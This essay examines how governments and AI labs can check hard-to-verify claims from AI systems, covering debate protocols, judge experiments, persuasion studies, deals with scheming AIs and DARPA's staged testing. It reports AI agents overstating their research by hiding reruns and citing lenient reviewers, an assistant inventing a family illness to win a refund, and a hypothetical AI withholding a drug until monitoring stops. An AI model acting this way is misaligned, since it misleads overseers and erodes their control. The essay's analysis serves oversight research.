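A dishonest debater may be able to build an argument with a flaw that neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose a 617-digit number is the product of two large primes, and a debater falsely says that it is prime. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor, which makes 1,000 claims, of which exactly one is false.

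The honest opponent can quickly show that the number is not prime, using tests that do not find its factors. But it cannot tell which range contains the factor, so if it has to pick one claim to dispute, it will pick a true one 999 times in 1,000 and lose the debate. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either.

(For this question the judge could run the fast test and ignore the debate. Questions about whether a model is safe have no such test.)

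In prover–estimator debate, the first AI, the prover, still divides its argument into claims, but its opponent, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim.

With the 1,000 ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover cannot tell the false claim from the true ones, so it cannot show that any of these probabilities is wrong. The prover's conclusion needs all 1,000 claims to be true, but on average one is false, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion.

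The method would also reject an honest argument that depended on 1,000 steps, each only 99.9% certain. Its guarantee covers arguments whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the probabilities. An AI could meet this condition with several separate lines of evidence that its successor is safe, but not with one long chain of reasoning. Nobody knows whether there is a strong argument of this form for the safety of a very capable model.

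### How well people judge debates

The theory assumes that a judge can assess the last small claim correctly, so researchers have tested debate on real judges. In early experiments, judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read, and the debaters could quote from it. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The adviser had instructions to argue for the wrong answer half the time (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) compared judges who had the help of a debate with judges who had no help.

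| Experiment | Judges | Correct without debate | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | 74% (single adviser) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Weaker AI models | 48% (no help) | 76% |

The laboratory with the 400-page report is like a judge with a single adviser. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes with human advisers happened because the adviser hid the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* also describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result.

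In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system grows. They tested four games, including debate and one in which a model hides a malicious flaw in a program, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about 91%. At a 400-point gap, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in debate and at most 14% in the other games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that success fell in all four games as the stronger system improved.

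The early experiments may make debate look more effective than it is, because the judges had not read the story but could understand quotations from it as well as anyone. The judge of a safety report can read the whole report and still lack the expertise to understand it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is closer to that situation. It tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries that required specialist knowledge, and recorded their opinions before the debate to separate its effect from what they already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. If debate made no difference, a change that large would have happened by chance about 3% of the time. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the p-value for that rise was 1.0, so it is no evidence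 of a benefit. Results for the weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvements to declines.

A judge who is right 58% of the time, about true and false claims alike, gives verdicts with a likelihood ratio of only 58/42, or about 1.4. If the laboratory thought the safety claim had a 10% chance of being true, a favourable verdict would raise that to 13%. A favourable verdict from a judge who was right 88% of the time would raise it to 45%. The laboratory could improve on either figure by asking several judges, if they did not all make the same mistakes.

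*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests another use of debate, in which the judge's verdict becomes the reward for training the stronger model. If this works, debate might improve the research before anyone judges the final report. But if the judge is easy to fool, this training would teach the model to fool judges.

### How AI agents report their own research

Debate matters more when AI agents report their results inaccurately, as they did in a test that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026 (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a way of improving a language model after its main training. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

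On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Most of the improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeatedly done nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary randomly by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. Both write-ups also made old ideas sound new.

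Owen and Bye are unsure whether to call this cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The distinction makes little difference to the laboratory, because the reported score is too high in each case. Epoch found the problem by reading the models' working notes, but many developers do not release such records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% with the execution records or random starting values needed to reproduce a run.

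*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a different weakness. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to the model and further money for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

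The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost without help. But they gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect unfamiliar data. When those failed, it concluded that no such signal would work, which Viet Nguyen, who graded the agent's paper, called "a huge leap".

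Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The difference may be because Epoch's models were given the task of raising a score, while these agents were given a question to answer. But an honest report can still mislead. If a safety researcher's agent runs six weak tests for a hidden fault and truthfully reports that none found anything, a hurried reader may conclude that the fault isn't there.

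The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, and the test is easy to repeat with any unpublished paper whose authors are willing.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. But the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and in their final reports they cited a more lenient tool that had reviewed the early drafts favourably. These results do not show that AI reviewers can recognise good research, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

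Ordinary peer review would not solve the laboratory's problem either. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. An AI developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that writes complete papers for about $15 each. If an expert's time costs $600 a day, one day of review costs as much as generating 40 papers, and Kirgis and colleagues needed experts to spend days on each review.

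An older experiment, with models from 2025, had more basic failures. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) let AI agents attempt four research projects. Three failed, and the agents sometimes declared success despite obvious problems. When one ambitious design ran too slowly, the agent replaced it with a simpler one and described the change as an improvement. The fourth project produced a paper reporting that a method for detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training did not work well. A conference for AI-written research accepted the paper.

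### What the laboratory can test

AI can do useful safety research when the problem is easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known faults that have public benchmarks or automated tests. It compared the agents with 28 people who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on the fault in question. The paper warns that success on these faults may not extend to open-ended research. It did not check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks, and it tested for damage to the model's abilities in only three areas.

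These results fit both Christiano's view and Wentworth's. People can check whether a known fault has become rarer, so they can delegate the work of reducing it. But the claim that the next model is safe also covers faults that nobody has thought to measure.

The laboratory can test part of that broader claim by planting faults. One team trains 60 small models and secretly gives 30 of them a defect, such as giving bad medical advice whenever the user mentions a certain city. The AI must then identify the faulty models using the method it proposes for its successor. The judges do not need to understand the method to score this blind test.

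Even if the AI found all 30 planted faults and raised no false alarms, its method could still miss up to about 10% of such faults, because a method with that miss rate would find all 30 about 4% of the time. If one new model in ten develops a serious hidden fault, a method that misses 10% of them would leave about a 1% chance of an undetected fault in the successor, ten times the 0.1% the AI reported. To support the AI's figure, the laboratory would need to test the method on about 300 planted faults with no misses.

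Even then, planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones in a larger and more capable model, so a poor score would be more conclusive than a good one. If the AI missed ten of the 30 planted faults, the laboratory could reject the 0.1% estimate without reading the 400 pages.

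## When the AI asks for something in return

The laboratory's AI asked for nothing in exchange for its safety report. Suppose instead that a company's AI tells the health ministry that a deadly flu virus will begin to spread within two weeks, and that it has designed a drug to stop the virus. The AI says it will hand over the design if the ministry gives it ten times its computing power, stops monitoring its actions and starts building factories today.

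There seems to be no documented case of an AI model withholding a discovery until people met its terms. In the nearest example, people offered the terms. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, and in some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to bring its objections to Fish.

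AI assistants have also made false claims in support of a user's request. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the deadline for claims. Simulated recipients answered their messages. One model, Fable 5.1, told five organisations about the user's mother's illness and falsely gave it as the reason for the late request. Three assistants threatened court proceedings. The test shows that the models can invent reasons to get a request granted, but not that they wanted anything for themselves.

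### What an unprovable warning can convey

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker can lie without penalty and the listener can't check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from such statements. In their model, the speaker reveals only a range that contains the truth, and the ranges get wider as the two sides' interests differ more.

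Suppose the severity of the danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the AI knows the value. The ministry wants to provide one unit of computing power for each point of severity, but the AI always wants 10 units more than that. If the ministry believed the exact figures the AI reported, the AI would add 10 to each, so the ministry can't believe them.

The ministry can believe a vaguer report, though. Suppose the AI reports only whether the severity is "mild" (below 30) or "serious" (anything higher), and the ministry provides the average for that range, which is 15 units for mild and 65 for serious. At a severity of exactly 30, the AI would like 40 units, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 it prefers 15 and above 30 it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie.

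The largest number of grades the AI can credibly report is the largest *n* for which

2 × *n* × (*n* − 1) × (extra units the AI would like) < 100

| Extra units the AI would like | Grades of severity it can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 25 or more | 1, which tells the ministry nothing |

If an AI benefits from less monitoring no matter how mild the danger is, it would report a terrible virus whether or not there was one. Its warning alone is therefore almost no evidence that the virus exists.

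The model assumes that the ministry knows how far the AI's aims differ from its own, which nobody can yet measure well. It also assumes that the AI loses nothing by lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this as one extreme and studies what happens when a liar does lose something. A developer could give an AI something to lose by checking its past warnings and withdrawing it if any were false, but this would work only if the AI's behaviour responds to the prospect of being withdrawn.

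### What silence can convey

At the other extreme, the claimant can withhold evidence but can't lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this case in 1981. Suppose the drug works in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of patients, each equally likely, and the AI knows the figure and can prove it at no cost. The better the ministry thinks the drug is, the more it will give the AI.

If the AI always kept quiet, the ministry would assume the average, 50%. An AI with a drug that works in 75% or 100% of patients would therefore do better to prove it. The ministry would then take silence to mean 0%, 25% or 50%, which average 25%, so an AI with a 50% drug would do better to prove it too. That leaves 0% and 25%, which average 12.5%, so an AI with a 25% drug would also prove it, and only an AI with a useless drug would keep quiet.

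The argument fails if proof is dangerous. For example, the drug's design might reveal how to make the virus deadlier. Suppose 10% of such claims are true, but proving 40% of the true ones would be too dangerous. Out of 1,000 claims, 60 come with proof. The other 940 include 40 true ones, so a claim without proof still has about a 4% chance of being true.

The ministry can learn more from a refusal by offering a safer way to prove the claim, such as a secure laboratory where a few virologists examine the design. If only 2% of true claims were too dangerous to prove even there, a claim from an AI that still refused would have about a 0.2% chance of being true. This assumes that the AI knows whether its drug works. An AI that is guessing may have no proof to give, but then it had no grounds for such a confident claim.

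### Promises too large to ignore

Suppose the ministry puts the chance that the claim is true at one in a billion, and the AI replies that the virus will kill all eight billion people. On average, accepting the deal would save eight lives. If that doesn't persuade the ministry, the AI can raise the average to 100 billion lives just by adding that 10²⁰ future people would never be born.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a mugger threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people unless he is given five dollars. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile, however unlikely it is that God exists.

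Treating longer and more complicated stories as less probable does not keep large threats in check because, as Yudkowsky points out, a very short story can contain a very large number. In arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of 3 with 7.6 trillion levels. Adding one more arrow barely lengthens the story, but it increases the threat far more than any reasonable penalty for length could offset.

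According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson first proposed a "leverage penalty", under which the probability assigned to a claim falls as the number of people affected rises. If one decision affects N people, only about one person in N can be in a position to make it. Multiplying a probability of 1/N by N lives gives an expected value of one life, whatever number the mugger names. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could rule out a claim even when it was probable enough to take seriously. A promise to save 10³⁰ people would start with a probability of 1 in 10³⁰, and no test the ministry could run would make much difference.

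A milder penalty is easier to accept. A liar can make a promise of any size, while an honest claimant has to report what the discovery can do, so very large promises are more likely to come from liars.

Another reply puts a ceiling on how much any outcome can be worth. For example, the ministry could value saving N lives at

N × 10 billion / (N + 10 billion)

This value never exceeds 10 billion lives, so a one-in-a-billion chance is worth at most ten. The drawback is that saving two trillion people for certain would count as only 0.5% better than saving one trillion. The ceiling also gives little protection against claims that are somewhat more likely, since a one-in-a-million chance could still be worth nearly 10,000 lives.

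The ministry could instead ignore very small probabilities. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends this but acknowledges that the cut-off is a little arbitrary. The cut-off also has to be very low because, as *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out, people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks. Small risks also add up. A ministry that ignored 1,000 separate dangers, each with a one-in-two-million chance, would be ignoring a total risk of about 1 in 2,000.

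For an institution, trying to avoid exploitation works better than any of these formulas, because others will learn what it pays for. Suppose one untestable promise in 10,000 is true and each request costs $1 million to grant. Granting them all costs $10 billion for each true promise. If word gets out and false promises multiply a hundredfold, that cost rises to about $1 trillion. A policy of refusing untestable promises prevents this, though it may one day reject a true one. The flu drug is different because the ministry can itself look for the virus and test the drug.

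### Persuasive AI and accurate AI

Officials who discuss the claim with the AI will face a very persuasive speaker. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue for political positions in conversations with 76,977 British adults. They compared the participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group and checked 466,769 of the models' claims for accuracy.

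Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But it made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction and 78% under others. Changes to the models themselves had mixed effects:

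| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Automatically choosing the most persuasive of several replies, in open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training open models on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 points, possibly chance | +4.9 points |

More persuasive models were often, but not always, less accurate. Among models with the same later training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Errors seem to come mainly from making many claims.

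*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) matched AI against elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. Its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Listeners were very poor at noticing inaccuracy, with almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims and their sense that the speaker had made things up.

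The ministry could therefore limit the AI to a short written case. It would also need to check whether the case omits important context, as well as whether each fact is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. An instruction to use only accurate claims cut the increase to 4.6 points and left the decrease at 11.0. The remaining increase came partly from true facts presented without their context. When the researchers followed the misleading conversations with a correction, belief fell below its starting level, which is a good reason to let a critic reply.

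Officials may not learn from experience which advisers to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI. Those who saw the right answer after each discussion followed an always-right adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21%. Without the answers, the always-wrong adviser persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, but the difference was not reliable. A ministry weighing an AI's breakthrough claim also lacks the answer until someone tests the claim.

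Knowing that the speaker has a motive may not help much either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports on a sales AI that steered people towards sponsored books. When people got a warning and the books were labelled, sponsored books fell from about 61% of choices to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

These experiments tested members of the public and students, mostly in short conversations. Experts with time to consult colleagues might resist better. Still, the ministry can reduce the risk at little expense by having one group question the AI and another group, which sees only the evidence, make the decision.

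### Honest deals with AI systems

Refusing every bargain can also do harm, because an AI may have information that people badly need. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying the AI for it. A schemer is an AI that strategically hides goals its developers did not intend. An early schemer is probably too weak to take control and can expect its developer to replace it with a model that has different goals, so it might settle for a modest payment.

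In one possible deal, the developer would donate money to a foundation, which would spend it on the AI's behalf for any harmless purpose. In return, the AI would show how it had deceived people, report security flaws it knew of and stop sabotaging safety research. Most of the money would stay in reserve until people could confirm that the AI had kept its side. In models of cheap talk, paying for accurate reports brings the developer's and the AI's interests closer, so the reports become more informative.

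The deal works only if the AI trusts the promise enough to act on it. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of escaping with something it values at 100, and the developer promises it something it values at 10 if it gives up that chance. Accepting makes sense if the developer is at least 10% likely to keep its promise.

Even 10% may be hard to achieve, since developers routinely deceive models in tests and control what they see. *Making Credible Deals With AI* (Potham, 2026) notes that a laboratory could fabricate a signed contract. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that people should sometimes refrain from lying to AI systems so that they can negotiate credibly. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns this into rules for a company. The company would reserve special tags for statements it promised were true, block outsiders from using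 them and publish regular reports on whether it had complied. It would also try to compensate models harmed by deception. But it would have to give up some tests that rely on false offers, and those tests can reveal dangerous behaviour.

Another objection, raised by Transformer, is that paying $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming could encourage a model to scheme and save the evidence. A deal with one copy of a model might not bind the others. Nobody knows what, if anything, a model wants, although supporters reply that a deal only needs to change its behaviour. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* says that a company may also lack the authority to promise what the AI asks for, and favours deals that people can verify soon.

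That preference seems right. Engineers can confirm a reported security flaw within days, but they can't confirm a promise never to seize control. A small, honest trade for information about a flaw could be worthwhile even if larger bargains never work. Such a trade is also very different from the flu case, in which the AI asks for more power and less monitoring before anyone has verified anything.

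### Deciding the claim and the request separately

The ministry has to decide whether the drug works and whether to end the monitoring. Suppose the drug would be worth $100 billion and has a 2% chance of working, while ending the monitoring carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Accepting the deal is then worth

2% × $100 billion − 1% × $1 trillion = −$8 billion

Suppose the AI proves that the drug works but keeps the design secret until people agree to stop monitoring it. The deal seems to be worth $90 billion. But the AI has shown that it will let a pandemic spread if people refuse, so leaving it unmonitored is much more dangerous than it seemed. If the chance of disaster is really 20%, accepting the deal would lose $100 billion on average, even though the drug works.

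So even after a proof that the drug works, the ministry should judge the request as if the AI had no drug to offer. Meanwhile, the ministry can look for the design elsewhere. The company could search the AI's records or give another model the same problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, as Google's hidden circuit showed.

This rule can be expensive. If the chance of disaster is in fact only 1%, refusing a proven drug gives up $90 billion on average. Applying the rule to trivial requests would also be silly. If the AI asked only for a $1 million donation to a children's hospital in exchange for a proven drug, the ministry should pay. The rule matters most when a request would give the AI more power or make it harder for people to check or reverse what it does.

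It is harder to separate the request from the claim when the AI asks for the resources to test the claim. The AI might say that it needs $2 million of computing power to find out whether the drug blocks the virus. A 2% chance of $100 billion is worth $2 billion, so the test is worth its price. The risk is that the AI will use the computing power for something else. The ministry can avoid most of that risk, and avoid giving the AI lasting power, by running the AI's program on the ministry's own isolated computers.

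Sometimes the test requires access. Suppose it involves delicate experiments on the live virus, and giving the AI direct control of the laboratory carries a 0.1% chance of the $1 trillion disaster. Having technicians follow the AI's instructions instead would cut that chance to 0.01%, but they would complete the test only 80% of the time.

| Who runs the experiments | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net |
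|---|---|---|---|
| The AI directly | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Technicians following its instructions | $1.6 billion | $0.1 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The technicians are the better choice, and they can also refuse any step that seems to have nothing to do with the drug. But if they could complete the test less than 55% of the time, giving the AI direct control would be better. The ministry would then have to weigh the claim and the request together, and get its estimates of the benefit and the danger from a source other than the AI.

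## Paying for a check: staged tests, outside panels and payment on proof

An institution that wants an independent opinion on a claim has to find competent people and pay them, preferably without spending $20 million every time. The US government faces this problem with quantum computers. Companies say they can build machines worth billions of dollars, but a full test would take years, and the designs are trade secrets. In July 2024 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033, which DARPA defines as one whose computations are worth more than the machine costs.

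### Three stages of scrutiny

| Stage | What the company has to show | Expected length | Most it can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Its concept for the whole machine is plausible | 6 months | $1 million |
| B | Its research plan deals with the main risks | 12 months | $15 million |
| C | The machine can be built as designed and will work as intended | 36 months | $300 million |

DARPA pays companies in instalments as they complete each step. Its *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), an invitation to new applicants, offers up to $150,000 at the first meeting of Stage A, $500,000 at a design review in the fourth month and $350,000 for the final report. Near the end of the stage, the government's experts explain the design back to the company as they understand it. This should expose misunderstandings before anyone spends more.

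In Stage C the experts test components and prototypes. DARPA's payments in any year cannot exceed half of what the company spends on developing its machine, so a company that spends $100 million can receive at most $50 million. A company that privately doubted its design would have to waste a lot of money to collect DARPA's, although some of what it wasted would be its investors' money.

The companies continue their work during the testing. That leaves little force in the argument Utah's supporters made about cold fusion, that waiting for proof would let other countries get ahead.

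Companies must show the experts their designs, plans and hardware. In return, the government can share material supplied for verification only with DARPA's staff, its support contractors and the initiative's own team, and it needs written permission to release the material further or use it to manufacture anything. Outside contractors on the team must keep the material confidential and cannot have ties to a company in the programme or to its direct competitors. DARPA's rules keep out only competitors and the public, unlike the secrecy around Elf's oil detector, which kept out everyone competent to judge it.

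The public therefore learns which companies advance, but not the technical reasons. DARPA lists only companies with active contracts, so one that disappears from the list may have failed or withdrawn, or may be waiting for its next contract.

### Results by October 2026

DARPA chose 18 companies for Stage A in April 2025 (DARPA, 2025) and moved 11 of them to Stage B that November (DARPA, *Stage B Selection*, 2025). Four of the 11 (Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ) entered Stage C in October 2026 (Stanciuc, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*, 2026). They joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had come through an earlier pilot programme.

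If DARPA had offered all 18 companies Stage C funding at the start, it could have owed them $5.4 billion. Under the staged system, it could so far owe them at most about $1.4 billion.

No company has yet demonstrated a useful machine. DARPA thinks at least one will probably do so by 2033, because the companies face different obstacles. If each of the six in Stage C had an independent 15% chance, there would be a 62% chance that at least one would succeed. If they all depended on solving the same problem, that chance could be as low as 15%. DARPA's experts have seen the designs and are in a good position to judge how much the obstacles overlap, but outsiders cannot check their reasoning.

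The Department of War, which includes DARPA, also has a financial reason to hope that PsiQuantum passes. *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026) includes a conditional commitment to lend the company $150 million, announced while it was still in Stage C. One safeguard is that DARPA limits how long its programme managers can serve, so people who approved a project do not judge it indefinitely. But the initiative's second director, Micah Stoutimore, had been its deputy since the beginning, according to DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026).

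### A $1 million screen before a $20 million trial

The health ministry could also test the AI's drug in stages. When the AI asked for something in return, its claim had only a 0.3% chance of being true, and running the $20 million trial gained about $8 million on average. Suppose the ministry first pays specialists $1 million to study the evidence and repeat one inexpensive laboratory test. Their screen passes every true claim and a tenth of false ones, so about 10.3% of claims go on to the trial. The average cost of checking is

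$1 million + 10.3% × $20 million ≈ $3 million

The expected benefit before paying for the checks is still about $28 million, so the average gain rises to about $25 million. But the advantage shrinks if the specialists also reject true claims:

| Screen | Average cost of checking | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $8 million |
| Rejects no true claims | $3 million | $25 million |
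| Rejects 50% of true claims | $3 million | $11 million |
| Rejects 80% of true claims | $3 million | $3 million |

The screen does more harm than good once it rejects about 60% of true claims. This limit is much lower for more believable claims. If the AI had asked for nothing and its claim had a 1.8% chance of being true, the same screen would do more harm than good once it rejected only 10% of true claims, because each lost treatment would outweigh the savings on many trials.

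Passing too many false claims is less serious, because the ministry would still gain about $15 million on the 0.3% claim if 60% of them got through. That room for error matters because claimants may learn what the specialists look for. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* warns that AI models learn to "perform for the test". The ministry can tolerate some of this in the first screen, but not in the trial that decides whether it builds the factories.

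### Can anyone predict which findings will hold up?

DARPA also funded research on a cheaper screen, in which people or software predict whether a published finding would survive a repeat of the study. The project, SCORE, began in 2019 and involved 865 researchers. Adam Russell, who conceived it at DARPA, wanted something like a credit score for science, according to The New York Times (2026).

Researchers took claims from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published from 2009 to 2018, collected predictions about many of the claims, and repeated a sample of the studies (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that they successfully replicated 49% of the 164 papers they tested, and that the typical effect was less than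 half its original size.

They also tried to repeat the original calculations on the original data, but data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers they examined. With both the data and the computer code, they got exactly the published result for 77% of papers. When they had to rebuild the data from public sources, they did so for only 11%. An institution can save its checkers a lot of work by refusing to consider a claim until it has the data and code.

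Human predictions were useful but far from reliable. One team ran markets in which people traded on replication outcomes, and another organised structured group discussions. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* gives typical accuracies of 73% for the markets and 68% for the discussions. The Center for Open Science's announcement gives 76% and 78%, which are each method's best results across the different measures. Both methods were tested on only 37 replications, so their true accuracy could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

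Three AI systems did worse. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found that the systems could not tell findings that replicated from those that did not.

Newer systems have become better at predicting whether claims will replicate. In a contest that began in 2025, teams submitted a probability that each claim would replicate, and the organisers compared their scores with the score for answering 50% every time. No team beat that baseline in the first round. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy then rose from 51% to 63% in the second. In the third round, 8 of 15 teams beat the baseline, according to the Center for Open Science. Of the claims the systems rated most likely to replicate, 61% did, compared with 29% of those they rated least likely.

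Even a modestly accurate screen can be worth paying for. If the ministry's specialists were right 73% of the time about both true and false claims, their $1 million screen would raise the average gain on the 0.3% claim from $8 million to about $14 million. On the 1.8% claim, it would lower the gain from $148 million to about $116 million. These figures are probably optimistic for AI discoveries, since SCORE's forecasters judged familiar kinds of study in established fields.

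### Prizes, purchase commitments and escrow

The ministry could instead make the claimant pay for the trial and offer a $2 billion prize if the drug works. A claimant should then pay for the trial only if it thinks its chance of winning is above

$20 million / $2 billion = 1%

Someone who knows that a drug is useless has no reason to enter if the trial is accurate. But if the trial wrongly passes 5% of useless drugs, a fraud can spend $20 million for an average return of $100 million. Fraud would be unprofitable at this price only if the trial passed fewer than 1% of useless drugs, so a large prize needs an unusually strict test. The $20 million cost also shuts out honest claimants who cannot raise the money, a problem DARPA avoids by paying companies as they go.

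Prizes often lead to arguments about what counts as success. In 1714 Britain's Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. John Harrison's watch was accurate enough on a voyage to Barbados in 1764, but the officials in charge doubted that other makers could copy it. They paid him half the money after he explained how it worked and held back the rest until someone had made copies. Their worry was reasonable, because a navy needs many watches, but the requirement should have been set before Harrison built his.

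An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist or that nobody makes in large enough quantities. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines for poor countries against pneumococcal disease, which was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. Manufacturers agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose over the long term, and the fund raised the price to $7 for roughly the first fifth of the doses. The subsidy depended on countries ordering the vaccine, so one that passed its trials but that no country ordered would have earned nothing.

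The vaccines reached more than 150 million children over the next decade. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières objected that most of the subsidy went to Pfizer and GSK, which already had vaccines on sale or close to approval. The commitment therefore did little to reward discovery. It may still have persuaded the companies to build factories sooner, but nobody can know when they would have built them without it.

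Escrow helps when neither side trusts the other enough to go first. The ministry gives its payment to a neutral agent, and the claimant gives the agent the compound and its design. An agreed laboratory tests the compound. If it works, the agent releases the money to the claimant and the design to the ministry. If it fails, the agent returns each side's property. Elf could have put its first 200 million Swiss francs in escrow instead of paying the oil detector's inventors unconditionally. But a laboratory will still know any secret it learned during the test, and the agent can't undo the release of an AI that has already used unrestricted internet access to copy itself elsewhere.

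All three methods need a definition of success that both sides accept beforehand, which can be hard to settle even for ordinary experiments. When SCORE's researchers applied 13 reasonable definitions of a successful replication, the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. Nobody could have written a test for the function of Anthropic's ART enzymes before knowing what kind of function to look for. Success is even harder to define for a claim that a new AI model is safe, because the worst failure may come years after the payment. In such cases, an institution can pay for one stage of investigation at a time, as DARPA does, and decide after each whether the next is worth funding.

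### Who can check a claim for the government?

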